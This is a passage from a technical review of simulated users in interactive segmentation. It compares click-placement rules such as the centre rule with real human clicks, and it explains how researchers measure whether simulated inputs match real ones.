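Clicks that are kept on the object are still never wrong. The robot user that Marinov and colleagues designed for their tumour scans drops this restriction. It starts with the centre rule, then applies each of two changes at random, independently of the other. It may shift the click by up to 35 voxels (3D pixels) along each axis, and it may replace the click with a point outside the reference mask that looks bright on the scan, as a tumour would. In their preferred setting each change has a probability of 13.4%, so about a quarter of all clicks are altered.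 At the resolution of the scans, 35 voxels is at least 7 cm, much further than a person's hand would slip.

### Rules that use the system itself

All the rules so far treat the system as a black box. A user who knows how the software works might click more cleverly, and two kinds of rule try to imitate such a user.

Some robot users click where the system's output is uncertain. For many networks, the tester can estimate this uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and finding the pixels where the answers vary. Kohli and colleagues used two rules for graph-cut systems, one that marks the pixel with the least certain label and one that marks the pixel where a stroke would change the most labels. The idea comes from active learning, in which a program picks the examples whose labels are likely to improve it most, and a person labels them.

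The other kind is a greedy "perfect user". It tries a stroke at every pixel, runs the system each time and keeps the stroke that leaves the fewest wrong pixels:

next stroke = the position p with the lowest error( N(x, past strokes + p, m), reference mask )

This takes an enormous amount of computation. With one trial run per pixel, a single stroke on the largest photographs in the test could take 38,801 runs, and 20 strokes on each of 50 photographs could take almost 39 million. Even then, the result may not be the best possible, because a stroke that looks second best now might allow a better one later. Checking every pair of strokes would take about 1.5 billion runs per photograph of that size.

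### The comparison of five rules

Kohli and colleagues compared these three rules with the centre rule and with random positions. On each of the 50 photographs, every robot user started from the same few hand-made strokes and added 20 more. The score was the percentage of wrong pixels after each stroke, averaged over the photographs.

The greedy user did best, and the centre rule did only slightly worse. Random positions did badly, as expected. Both of the rules guided by the system also did badly, which was surprising because earlier work had recommended using uncertainty to guide a user's strokes.

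They offer two explanations. The first is that a stroke may provide more information when it corrects a pixel the system labeled wrongly with high confidence than when it corrects one labeled wrongly with low confidence. In the dog example, the system might label the shadow under the belly as dog with high confidence, but have low confidence in its labels for a few hairs along the back. Marking the hairs would correct only a few pixels, while marking the shadow would correct a large area.

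The second is that the system's cost function is slightly wrong. The mask with the lowest cost is often not the correct one, so an input that makes the system more certain may not make its mask more accurate. Kohli and colleagues' system always finds the mask with the lowest possible cost, so they could attribute the remaining errors to the cost function rather than to a failed search.

Another, simpler reason may be that the uncertainty rules, as described, don't restrict the stroke to wrong pixels. A stroke on an uncertain pixel that is already correct may change nothing, whereas the centre rule always corrects at least one mistake.

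The five rules were tested on only one system, a simplified version of GrabCut that learns the colours of object and background from the initial strokes and never updates them. Testing the others would have taken too long, because every new stroke changes their colour model. Kohli and colleagues warn that the conclusion may not hold for geodesic systems, which are more position-sensitive. Later papers suggest a broader result. Marinov and colleagues, for example, say in their study of tumour scans that the centre rule gave optimal results across four systems.

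In the first report of the experiment, Nickisch and colleagues call the centre rule a "novice user", because it knows nothing about the software, and the greedy rule an "advanced" one. But few real novices would make strokes almost as good as the best of 38,801 options. The centre rule is effective and takes little computation, which makes it a good way to find out what a system can do with excellent help. However, its near-optimal score is a reason to suspect that it overstates how well systems will perform with ordinary help.

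### What the rules assume

The centre rule makes five assumptions about the user, and most of the other rules share several of them.

1. **The user knows the exact answer.** Winter, Wimmer and colleagues (2026), in *MEOW*, a recent system for medical scans, make this step openly: they describe the user as having a mental model of the object's outline and then define that model as the reference mask. Yet Kohli and colleagues point out that shadows and pixels that mix two colours often make it hard to define a single correct outline.

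2. **The user never slips.** Under most rules, an object click is always on the object and a background click is always off it. McGuinness and O'Connor accept this although their own participants made mistakes. They argue that a system should obey its user's marks, and that one which tries to guess when the user has slipped will be frustrating. That may be a good principle for designing software, but it means the test can't show what a slip would cost. One of Amrehn and colleagues' random robot users does include slips, with the wrong label on 10% of its seeds.

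3. **The user always fixes the largest error next.** This requires the user to find every error and compare their sizes, and it equates size with importance. Kohli and colleagues give the example of a cow with a missing leg, which might be only 0.5% of the pixels but looks bad, while an error of 2% in an area of low contrast might not bother anyone. Random rules relax this assumption, but they replace it with chance and not with a user's priorities.

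4. **All inputs are equally easy.** A click aimed at the centre of the 5 × 5 block can miss by two pixels in any direction and still be correct. A click on the strip can't miss by even one pixel up or down. Both count as one click. McGuinness and O'Connor assume that a simulated stroke takes about as much effort, on average, as a real one, and call this "a significant assumption".

5. **The user never stops early.** McGuinness and O'Connor's robot user is a partial exception. It stops when the only remaining errors are in the single row of pixels on either side of the object's true edge, because people rarely notice errors that small. Antonov and colleagues assumed that people would probably stop at an IoU of about 0.95, where a click marker can be bigger than the error. That is far stricter than the 0.79 or so that the doctors in Reen and colleagues' study accepted. The difference matters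 because the last few points are expensive: on a set of finely detailed objects, SkipClick needed an average of 6.00 clicks to reach 90% IoU and 9.89 to reach 95%.

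## What it means for simulated inputs to match real ones

Researchers who call a robot user "realistic" may be claiming any of four things:

- Its inputs land in the same places as people's inputs.
- It behaves as people do over a whole session.
- A system gets the same score with it as with people.
- Competing systems come out in the same order.

Although a perfect copy of a person would satisfy all four, an imperfect copy can satisfy one and fail the others, so each claim needs its own measure.

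### The same places

One simple measure pairs every real click with every simulated click and averages the distance between them. Antonov and colleagues calculate this distance by adding the horizontal and vertical distances, scaled by the object's width and height.

Mean distance from the real clicks can give a worse imitation a lower, and therefore better, score. Suppose a third of people click 0.2 of the way along a dog, a third at 0.5 and a third at 0.8. A robot user that copies this pattern exactly has a mean distance of 0.27, while one that always clicks at 0.5 has a mean distance of 0.20.

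The Wasserstein distance, which Antonov and colleagues also report, avoids this. It is the smallest average distance the simulated clicks would have to move to match the real ones. In the example it is 0 for the exact copy and 0.20 for the robot user that always clicks at 0.5.

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether two sets of clicks could plausibly come from the same distribution. In one dimension, it compares the share F of each set that lies at or before each position x, and takes the largest gap:

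D = max over x of | F_real(x) − F_simulated(x) |

The two-dimensional version compares the shares in the four quadrants around a point. For the robot user that always clicks at 0.5, D is 1/3, because a third of the real clicks lie before 0.5 and none of the simulated ones do. A gap of that size could easily be chance with ten clicks in each set, but almost certainly isn't with a hundred in each. Antonov and colleagues count an object as matched if the test finds no significant difference, so an object can pass just because few people clicked on it.

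If a simulator gives every pixel x a probability p(x) of receiving the next click, a tester can also calculate how probable it made the N clicks that people actually placed:

L = (1/N) Σ log p(x_i)

*Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) uses this formula for the points where people's eyes rest on a picture. With base-2 logarithms, L is measured in bits, and a gain of one bit means that the real points became twice as probable on average. The formula doesn't suit the centre rule, which gives one pixel a probability of 1 and all others 0, because a single real click on any other pixel makes L minus infinity.

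None of these measures covers how clicks combine in a session. Suppose users have to select two dogs, and everyone clicks once on each, with half starting on the left. Half of all clicks then land on each dog. A robot user that draws two clicks independently from this pool matches where people click, but it clicks the same dog twice in half of its sessions. A system that selects the second dog without being asked would then gain an advantage over other systems that it wouldn't have with people.

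### The same behaviour over a session

Marinov and colleagues define five measures to compare whole sessions and average each one over the scans that a user annotates. The formulas evidently apply only to clicks that mark a tumour, since a correct background click should fall outside the reference mask.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference mask | Share of clicks that land on the mask |
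| Centredness | For clicks on the mask: distance to the edge ÷ (distance to the edge + distance to the centre) |
| Spread over objects | Number of separate objects clicked ÷ the number of objects or of clicks, whichever is smaller |
| Nearness of stray clicks | For clicks off the mask: average of 1 ÷ distance to the mask |
| Share of clicks that help | Share of clicks after which the Dice score rises |

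Centredness is 1 at the centre of an object and 0 at its edge. Nearness is 1 for a click that misses by one voxel and 0.1 for a click that misses by ten. Nearness is undefined for a user who never misses, because the formula would divide by zero. The example below enters 0 for such a user, which treats them like one who misses by a very large distance.

The user shift combines the five. For a robot user R and a group of n annotators A, it is the average gap over all annotators and all measures M_i:

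user shift = (1/n) · (1/5) · Σ_A Σ_i | M_i(R) − M_i(A) |

With invented values for two annotators, Ana and Ben:

| Measure | Ana | Ben | Robot user | Gap to Ana | Gap to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Centredness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Spread | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nearness | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Clicks that help | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
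| Sum | | | | 1.40 | 0.80 |

The gaps add up to 2.20, and dividing by ten gives a user shift of 0.22. Marinov and colleagues multiply by 100, which would make it 22.

A user shift of zero still wouldn't guarantee equal scores. For example, a scan might show five large tumours and five tiny ones, with each click adding the tumour it lands on to the mask. If a doctor clicks the centres of the five large tumours and a robot user clicks the centres of the five tiny ones, the two users have identical values on all the measures, but the doctor's mask covers far more of the tumour tissue.

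### The same score

Marinov and colleagues measure the match in scores by the mean Dice difference. After each of ten clicks on each scan, they take the gap between the Dice score with the robot user and the score with an annotator, ignoring its sign. They then average over clicks, scans and annotators:

Dice difference = average of | Dice(A, scan, click) − Dice(R, scan, click) |

The Dice difference uses absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the robot user scores 0.10 higher than an annotator on one scan and 0.10 lower on another, their average scores are equal but the Dice difference is 0.10. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the robot user makes a system look better or worse than it is.

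*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach in between. It sorts 165 customer service tasks into five bands of difficulty, then compares an AI agent's success rates with simulated customers and with real people within each band. If the agent fails more easy tasks with simulated customers than with real people, but passes more hard ones, the two differences therefore don't cancel out.

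A robot user can get the same score as a real person while behaving differently. For example, a robot user that never slips but overlooks small errors might score exactly as well as a person who sometimes slips but notices every error.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. In the first user study by Marinov and colleagues, the user shift and the Dice difference had a correlation of 0.89 across the robot users tested, so those that behaved more like real users mostly had scores closer to real users' scores. That evidence comes from one system, four annotators and ten scans, and many of the robot users were variants of a single design.

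In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) ranked simulated users by how closely their dialogues resembled real ones and by how well they predicted success rates. The two rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons. But some of this mismatch arose because the success labels came from a formula that included each simulated user's patience and attitude, which had no effect on what the user did in the dialogue.

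### The same order

The usual measure of order is a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ (tau). It takes every pair of systems and checks whether the simulator and the people put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Three systems form three pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.33.

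Bernard and Balog give an example of a simulator that ranks chatbots correctly but gets their scores wrong. Two chatbots score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.15 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.8. Both simulators have a τ of 1 because they rank the chatbots in the same order as real users, but the second gives a poor chatbot a high score.

Conversely, scores from a robot user can be close to the real ones but put the systems in the wrong order. For example, if two systems score 0.80 and 0.82 with people, and 0.81 and 0.80 with a robot user, each score is within 0.02 of the real one, but the order is reversed. This can't happen if every score matches exactly.

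Lifelike behaviour also does not guarantee that a simulated user will rank systems in the right order. In *SimEval-IR*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested simulated users of search engines on ten search systems. One simulated user favoured results near the top of the list, whatever they contained. Another worked down the list, clicked on relevant results and could stop once satisfied. On one set of real search sessions, the user that ignored content was closer to real behaviour on every measure where the two differed. Yet it ordered about 21 of the 45 pairs of systems correctly (τ = −0.07), while the other user ordered about 41 correctly (τ = 0.82).

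The reference order in that test came from assessors' judgements of which documents were relevant, not from people using the ten systems. The systems were also artificial, made by adding varying amounts of noise to the correct ranking. Still, a simulated user that ignores content can hardly distinguish good search results from bad ones, however natural its clicks look.

A τ from a handful of systems is also imprecise. *AutoSim* (2026), which presents a simulated user for conversational search, reports a τ of 0.66 on twelve systems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.90. For the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on the next year's. A high τ is easy to get when systems differ widely in quality, but testers mostly need help comparing systems of similar quality.

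### People's agreement as a ceiling

Two people given the same task will rarely click on the same pixel. A simulator can't match both of them exactly, so at best it can match them as closely as another person would. Its match score therefore means little unless it is compared with how closely people match each other.

Research on eye movements has a standard way of estimating this ceiling. Researchers leave out one observer, build a probability map from the others' fixations and calculate L for the one they left out. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) points out that nobody can predict differences between observers from their fixations alone, so without further knowledge about a person, the best prediction of where they will look is a smoothed average of where everyone else looked. Agrawal and colleagues found that including the person's own fixations inflated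 the result by 0.30 to 0.35 bits, so leaving them out is essential.

Two groups of real users can differ noticeably even in inputs as simple as clicks. Antonov and colleagues collected clicks on the same objects from people at computers and people on phones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant difference for 62% to 70% of objects, depending on the dataset. If the device made no difference, the figure should have been about 95%. A simulator that passed on 70% of objects would match people at computers about as well as people on phones do.

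To set a benchmark for simulated customers, Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups of people do the same tasks. On a scale that combines behaviour, success rates and ratings, the groups scored 92.7 out of 100 against each other, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. Even groups of people don't match each other perfectly, so the simulator's shortfall is about 17 points rather than 24.

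The ceiling is an estimate and can be too low. On one set of photographs, the old method put it at 0.87 bits per fixation, but the best model had already reached 1.07. Agrawal and colleagues raised the ceiling to 1.14 with a better method of turning a few people's fixations into a map. Their method blends in the same model's predictions, so the new ceiling could hardly have come out below the model's score. They answer the concern about leakage by saying that the model adds general knowledge of what people look at and isn't given the fixations it has to predict. Even so, the ceiling is above the model's score partly because of how they built it. The 0.07-bit gap between the two is more informative, since it shows how much other people's fixations add to the model's predictions.

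Similarly, the user shift can't reach zero when annotators differ, because the formula compares the robot user with each annotator separately. In the example above, a robot user that copied Ana perfectly would have no gap to Ana and gaps totalling 0.80 to Ben, which gives a user shift of 0.08, the lowest possible value in this example.

### Why the average user may be nobody

A robot user halfway between Ana and Ben on every measure would also have a user shift of 0.08. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a copy of a real person from a blend of two people. With three or more annotators, a robot user set to the median on each measure scores at least as well as a copy of any of them, even if no annotator behaves that way.

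Averaging click locations causes the same problem. If half the users click on a dog's head and half on its hindquarters, the average click is on its ribs, where nobody clicked. A system that handles clicks on the ribs well might still fail for both groups. Antonov and colleagues show photographs where real clicks form several clusters and the centre rule's click represents only some of them.

Population averages can also hide this problem. Zhou and colleagues found that people were polite in 15.3% of their turns. A simulator would match that figure if every customer were polite 15.3% of the time, or if about one customer in seven were always polite and the rest never were.

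*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) altered a simulator's answers until its mean accuracy equalled the human average, and concluded that matching human accuracy is not enough for a faithful simulation. If half of a class gets nine out of ten questions right and the other half gets five, a simulated pupil who always gets seven has the right mean but resembles no one in the class. A better design is to simulate several different users and keep each one consistent for a whole session.

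### Is the right order enough?

A tester could object that most of this doesn't matter, because benchmarks exist to pick the best system and equally inflated scores don't change which one that is. Balog and Zhai come close to this view in their book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), where a major criterion for a simulator is whether it helps to find the most effective system.

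Evidence from search engines supports the objection. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics rejudge which documents were relevant to 43 queries. The new judges often disagreed with the original ones and most systems' scores fell, but the ranking of the systems barely changed (τ of about 0.9). Since the ranking changed so little despite disagreement between people, it might also change little when a robot user is imperfect.

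There are two reasons for caution. First, some systems did change rank, especially those built on large language models, which were among the leaders. Second, judges' disagreements may partly cancel out over many queries, whereas a robot user repeats the same bias on every image. If that bias favours one kind of system, adding more images won't remove it.

The objection fails altogether when somebody uses the score to predict how long the work will take. Suppose a doctor takes 60 seconds to outline a tumour by hand, and each click takes 5 seconds. In a test with a robot user, system A needs 6 clicks (30 seconds) and system B needs 8 (40 seconds). With doctors, A needs 14 clicks (70 seconds) and B needs 16 (80 seconds). The robot user ranked the systems correctly, but the hospital would do better to buy neither, because outlining by hand, which the ranking left out, is faster than both.

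Antonov and colleagues estimate that, on photographs, real users need 5% to 29% more clicks than simulated users that follow the centre rule.

Safety decisions also depend on the score itself. A clinic might require a Dice score of at least 0.80 before it uses an outline to plan radiotherapy. If two systems score 0.86 and 0.83 with a robot user but 0.78 and 0.74 with doctors, the robot user ranks them correctly but hides the fact that both fall below the clinic's minimum. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues found that an agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A company relying on the higher figure would expect about 22 failures per 100 tasks, but would see about 36 with real customers.

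For such uses, Bernard and Balog require the simulated score to be within some tolerance of the real one, and let the tester choose the tolerance. In the clinic's case, if the simulated score might be off by 0.08, a system would need a simulated score of at least 0.88 to pass.

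## Where people click, compared with where robot users click

The centre rule is based on the assumption that people click in the middle of the largest error. Developers still rely on this assumption. For example, *UniPro* (2026), a system for medical scans, uses the rule to make its simulated clicks better reflect how users correct mistakes. Several teams have compared robot users with people, using photographs and 3D scans of rooms, and their results conflict. The smallest study had three participants, and the largest recorded more than 20 million clicks.

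### Twelve people and three systems

Kohli and colleagues designed the interface of their user study to match their robot user. The 12 participants decided only where to put each round dot and when to stop. The program set the dot's size using the robot user's rule. It also labelled each dot "object" or "background" by checking the reference mask, so nobody could apply the wrong label. The finished cut-out appeared next to the photograph as a target.

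Six participants knew some computer vision but not these systems, and the other six had no expertise in the field. Each person cut the object out of ten photographs three times, once each with GrabCutAdvanced, GrabCut and the simplified GrabCut on which Kohli and colleagues had compared their five rules. Every cut-out began with an outline computed from a few initial strokes, and the participant could then add up to 20 dots. Two groups of six started from different initial strokes.

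The table gives the final error, measured with the penalty from the tuning experiment (lower is better).

| System | People, group 1 | Robot user, same start | People, group 2 | Robot user, same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrabCutAdvanced | 0.442 | 0.00 | 0.422 | 0.00 |
| GrabCut | 0.610 | 0.112 | 0.871 | 0.069 |
| Simple GrabCut | 0.896 | 0.476 | 1.055 | 0.296 |

Both groups ranked the three systems in the same order as the robot user did. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. A random ranking of three systems would have matched one time in six, and the order was predictable because each version adds an improvement to the one below it.

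People and the robot user had similar errors for about seven strokes. After that, the robot user's error fell almost to zero while people's levelled off. Kohli and colleagues attribute this difference to people stopping once they were satisfied. The stroke counts support this explanation. The second group made 1,404 strokes over 180 cut-outs, just under eight each, so the errors were similar for about as long as a typical person kept working.

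The penalty also exaggerates the gap at the end. A mask with 1.5% of its pixels wrong scores 0, but one with 1.6% wrong scores 0.87. People most often stopped between 1% and 1.5%, so stopping slightly too early on a few photographs was enough to raise their average.

To see where people aimed, Kohli and colleagues divided each of the 1,404 strokes' distance from the edge of the error by the greatest distance possible in that error. This ratio is 1 at the centre and 0 at the edge. It averaged 0.89, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three systems. Random points in a round region would average 0.33, so people aimed for the middle.

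The ratio tests only part of the centre rule. It is measured within whichever error the person chose, so it can't show whether people chose the largest. It is also biased upward for thin errors, because every stroke in a strip one pixel wide has a ratio of 1.

The interface surely also brought people's clicks closer to the robot user's. It ruled out wrong labels, made the target clear and gave people no choice of tool. The photographs were small, so strokes had little room to differ. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that people place dots much as the robot user does when position is nearly all they decide.

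### 1,800 clicks on 40 photographs

A later study with an ordinary click tool found a much poorer match. Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues (2024) present 2,000 high-resolution photographs with reference masks in *TETRIS*. They used 40 of these in a user study, five from each of eight categories such as food, transport and wild animals. They recruited 600 people online and collected 15 first clicks per photograph. Each person saw the photograph and a copy with the target mask laid over it, and clicked once on the object.

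The team then used a neural network, RITM, to produce masks from these clicks. They selected the 40 masks that wrongly included the most and the 40 that missed the most. Another 1,200 people each corrected one of these errors with one click.

On average, the distance between a person's click and the centre rule's click was more than 15% of the object's diagonal, or over 75 pixels for an object with a 500-pixel diagonal. In some cases it was half the diagonal. The clicks were close together only on simple convex shapes, such as a pizza, and were furthest apart on long thin ones, such as a snake. On complicated shapes, people tended to click on the parts that stood out.

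Even so, most clicks fell near what an ordinary person would call the middle of the object. The centre rule uses the point furthest from the edge, which is often somewhere else. On a spoon, for instance, that point is in the bowl, but the middle of the whole spoon is on the handle.

The 15% figure overstates how wrong the rule is, because no single click could have been close to those of all 15 people. The team also picked the second-round masks with the largest errors, which gave people more room to disagree with the rule than they would have when correcting a typical mask.

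### Checking whether the display biases the clicks

A researcher who asks someone to click on an object has to indicate which one, and how they do so may affect where the person clicks. Several of the same researchers tested this before collecting the clicks for RClicks. Antonov and colleagues tried four ways of showing people the target and compared the resulting clicks with those made after reading a written description. They considered the description unbiased because the participant never sees a mask. They used 100 photographs and kept 47,725 valid clicks. For each way of showing the target, the table gives the share of photographs on which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant difference from the clicks made after reading the description.

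| What the participant saw | Share with no significant difference |
|---|---|
| The object on a grey background, in its original place | 0.58 |
| The same, then shifted to the top left corner | 0.56 |
| A black-and-white silhouette | 0.41 |
| The full photograph with a green border around the object | 0.37 |

People who were shown silhouettes clicked closer to the geometric centre of the object, so a study that used silhouettes could make the centre rule look more realistic than it is. Moskalenko and colleagues laid the target mask over the photograph. This display is more like the green border than the grey background, so the clicks they collected may have a different bias.

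Antonov and colleagues chose the grey background for the full collection. Participants saw the photograph for 1.5 seconds, the object alone for 2 seconds, and the photograph again for 1.5 seconds, and could then click. Written descriptions would have been less biased but often ambiguous, for example when a photograph contains several similar animals. They are even less useful for showing which part of a mask is wrong, so the team couldn't test the displays on later rounds and assumed that the best one for first clicks was also the best for corrections.

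On 42% of the photographs, clicks with the chosen display still differed significantly from clicks with a description, so this display is biased too. Some of that difference may be between groups of people, because each display had different participants.

The team also filtered out a participant's batch of ten clicks if fewer than seven hit the object, and any single click that landed more than one click radius outside it. This removes careless workers but also genuine slips, so the data can't be used to measure how often people miss.

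### How the clickability model works

Antonov and colleagues used the clicks to train a "clickability model", which estimates how likely people are to click on each pixel. Its inputs are the photograph, the reference mask and a map of the current error. It is a neural network adapted from one for segmentation, and it learns from target maps that the team built as follows:

1. Start with a grid of zeros and add 1 at every pixel that somebody clicked.
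2. Blur the grid, so that each click becomes a small hill.
3. Multiply each value by a blurred copy of the error region. This keeps nearly all the probability inside the error or just beyond its edge.
4. Divide by the total, so that the values add up to 1.

In symbols, the target probability of pixel x is

T(x) = C(x) · E(x) / Σ C(y) · E(y)

where C is the blurred grid of clicks, E is the blurred error region and the sum runs over all pixels y. The network adjusts its own map until it is as close to T as possible. To simulate a click, the tester draws a pixel at random from the network's map.

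If the blur in step 2 is too narrow, the map is a scatter of isolated points, and if it is too wide, the map shows no distinct features. The team tried twelve widths, from 0.01 to 120, and a width of 5 gave the best match on almost every measure.

They trained the model on part of the TETRIS photographs and tested it on the rest and on four other sets. The next table shows the share of objects for which simulated clicks did not differ significantly from real ones.

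| Simulated clicks | TETRIS | Other four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Any pixel in the error, with equal probability | 0.10 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Weighted by distance from the edge | 0.14 | 0.22–0.26 |
| Weighted by a model of where people look | 0.13 | 0.14–0.21 |
| Clickability model | 0.55 | 0.48–0.50 |

The clickability model matches people's clicks much better than the alternatives do. Its agreement with people is fairly close to the 62% to 70% agreement between people at computers and people on phones.

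Weighting by distance is only slightly better than choosing any pixel in the error. The Wasserstein distance from the real clicks was 0.16 with the weighting, 0.17 without it, and 0.08 with the clickability model. The shape of the error therefore explains only a little about where people click. The object's appearance must matter too, but not simply because people click where they would look, since the model of where people look did no better than the shape.

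The 0.14 is the score for weighted random sampling, not the centre rule. Because the centre rule never varies its click, it would do badly on this test wherever a few dozen people clicked in different places.

Simulated clicks that land close to real ones also seem to produce similar scores, at least for first clicks. Across the systems Antonov and colleagues tested, the average IoU after one simulated click correlated strongly with the average IoU after one real click.

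RClicks is weaker on corrections. For the later clicks, participants made single clicks at about 13 a minute, for two cents per ten, rather than working freely through a session, as Sporring notes. They had no cut-out of their own to finish, and someone who has to use the result might aim more carefully.

### A hundred annotators at work

The largest record of human corrections comes from *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators* (Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 2019), in which 100 full-time annotators made over 20 million clicks to produce masks for 2.5 million objects in photographs. A network first drew a mask from an existing box around each object. In each of three rounds, several days apart, annotators could place up to four clicks on the mask's errors, and the network then computed a new mask.

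Benenson and colleagues had designed the procedure with simulated annotators, and found that small changes to the simulation's assumptions affected the results. Random click errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels lowered the final IoU by 3%, and a standard deviation of 6 pixels lowered it by 7%. The IoU fell by 3% if the simulated annotator ignored segmentation errors smaller than 20 × 20 pixels, and by 8% if the limit was 30 × 30. The team points out that such choices could easily account for a 5% difference between two published systems.

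The team told the human annotators to click near the centre of each error. The clicks were nevertheless spread almost evenly over the error regions, and the team changed its simulated clicks to match. The even spread is weaker evidence against the centre rule than it looks, because the team also told annotators to spread several clicks across a large error. About 20% of the clicked regions received more than one click, and those regions account for over a third of all clicks, so some of the even spread comes from annotators following that instruction.

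The annotators' clicks fit another part of the rule better, the order from large errors to small. About 60% of clicks roughly followed this order, and 30% followed it exactly. The average size of the error also fell with each click in a round. People therefore tend to fix large errors first, but much less strictly than a program that counts pixels.

The annotators' stopping behaviour was the opposite of what Kohli and colleagues had seen. They used all four clicks in 70% of cases, correcting tiny details, and accepted the mask without clicking in only 2.1%. Benenson and colleagues suggest that these annotators cared more about quality than speed, and that it is easier to click on something slightly wrong than to judge whether a mask is good enough. Rounds with three clicks took longer than rounds with four, which fits this explanation, since an annotator who stops at three has to spend time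 deciding not to use the fourth.

### When people do better than the robot user

In several comparisons on 3D scans of rooms, systems scored higher with people than with robot users, or there was no clear difference. If people aim less precisely than the centre rule, their scores should have been lower, because robot users for these scans generally follow that rule too. *Easy3D* (2025), for example, takes its version of the rule from *AGILE3D* (2023), whose user study found that people and the robot user achieved comparable results.

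In *PinPoint3D*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) extended AGILE3D's method to parts of objects, such as the handle of a drawer. They recruited six people who had never used such a tool and gave them instructions, a demonstration and 15 minutes of practice. The participants then marked 5 to 10 parts in each of 20 scenes. The table shows the mean IoU in percent.

| Scans | Clicks per part | People | Robot user |
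|---|---|---|---|
| PartScan | 3 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| PartScan | 5 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| MultiScan | 3 | 64.5 | 55.1 |
| MultiScan | 5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

After three clicks, people were 7 to 9 points ahead of robot users, and after five the two were almost level. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as comparable, which is fair for five clicks but not for three.

People may lead at three clicks mainly because the robot user scored unusually low in the study. In the paper's main tests, which use more scenes, the robot user scored 65.9 to 68.4 on PartScan after three clicks and 60.8 to 62.7 on MultiScan. People's scores in the study are close to those figures, while the robot user's are well below them. Either the 20 scenes were unusually hard for the robot user, or the study counted clicks differently from the main tests.

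A smaller experiment better shows when people might have an advantage. *Interactive Object Segmentation in 3D Point Clouds* (2022) compared a robot user with three people. On 20 random objects, people scored slightly lower than the robot user after five clicks (an IoU of 78.1 against 79.8). On ten pictures hanging on walls, they scored much higher (49.6 against 32.0), but after ten clicks their lead on the pictures had shrunk to 2.5 points.

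A picture is almost flat against the wall, so only its colour separates it from its surroundings. If the system's mask spills over the wall, the largest error is a stretch of wall, and a robot user following the centre rule clicks in the middle of it, perhaps a metre from the frame. A person can click right beside the frame, which might give the system more information about where the picture ends. The paper concludes that its simulation is representative of human input. That seems right for the random objects, but the gap of 17.6 points on the pictures is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, even allowing for the small sample of ten objects.

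People also did better in a large comparison of mostly photographs, though against weaker rules. *Benchmarking Human and Automated Prompting in the Segment Anything Model* (Quesada, Fowler and colleagues, 2024) compared clicks from people who had used the model on 16 sets of images with six automatic ways of choosing points. Most of these automatic methods pick points from the reference mask. People had the higher mean IoU on 15 of the 16 sets, and the automatic methods scored 29% lower on average. On dogs, people scored 0.848 and the best automatic method 0.780. On underground salt domes in seismic images, the scores were 0.844 and 0.588.

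The six automatic methods did not include the centre rule, and none of them corrects errors round by round as people did. Quesada and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving each method the number of points that worked best for it, but the results are still little evidence of whether a robot user that responds to the output would do worse than people.

### Why the studies disagree

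Part of the conflict arises because the two studies measure clicks differently. Suppose a snake is 200 pixels long and 10 wide, and somebody clicks on its midline, 60 pixels from the middle. The click is as far from the edge as possible, so its ratio on the measure of Kohli and colleagues is 1. On the measure of Moskalenko and colleagues, it is off by 30% of the diagonal. Now suppose somebody clicks 15 pixels from the centre of a pizza 100 pixels across. The ratio is only 0.70, but the distance is just 11% of the diagonal. The snake is therefore a better match than the pizza on the first measure but a worse match on the second.

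The 12 people who aimed near the centre and the 1,800 clicks that missed it could both reflect a habit of keeping away from edges without looking for one particular point. On a pizza, this habit brings people close to the centre rule's click, but on a snake it leaves them a long line of points to choose from.

The tasks were also very different.

| Study | What people did | When they saw the new mask | Main comparison |
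|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and colleagues | Placed dots until satisfied | After each dot | Position and error |
| Moskalenko and colleagues | Made one click on an object or an error | Never | Position |
| Antonov and colleagues | Made one click per image | Never | Position |
| Benenson and colleagues | Placed up to four clicks per round | In the next round | Position, order and stopping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Marked several parts of a scene | During the session | IoU |

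People in the single-click studies clicked further from the centre than the 12 people with a brush. This could be because they didn't see the mask change, so they couldn't learn what a click does and adjust the next one, and they had little reason to be precise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the professional annotators also spread their clicks, despite being told to aim for the middle.

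The instructions probably explain most of the difference in when people stopped clicking. Kohli and colleagues let people move on when they were satisfied, and people did. Benenson and colleagues allowed four clicks per round to annotators who cared about quality, and most used all four. A robot user with a fixed number of clicks imitates those annotators reasonably well, but not somebody editing a holiday photograph.

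The 3D results compare scores, so they don't contradict the studies of where people click. People can click away from the centre and still score as well as robot users, or better, if the place they choose is more informative. On the evidence so far, this happens mainly when an object's shape is a poor guide to its outline, as with the pictures on the wall.

A better test would have people and the robot user segment the same objects with the same modern system, and record click positions and scores. The data that Quesada and colleagues used already contain the position of every human click and the IoU at each step for 6,000 images, so somebody would only have to run the centre rule on the same images.

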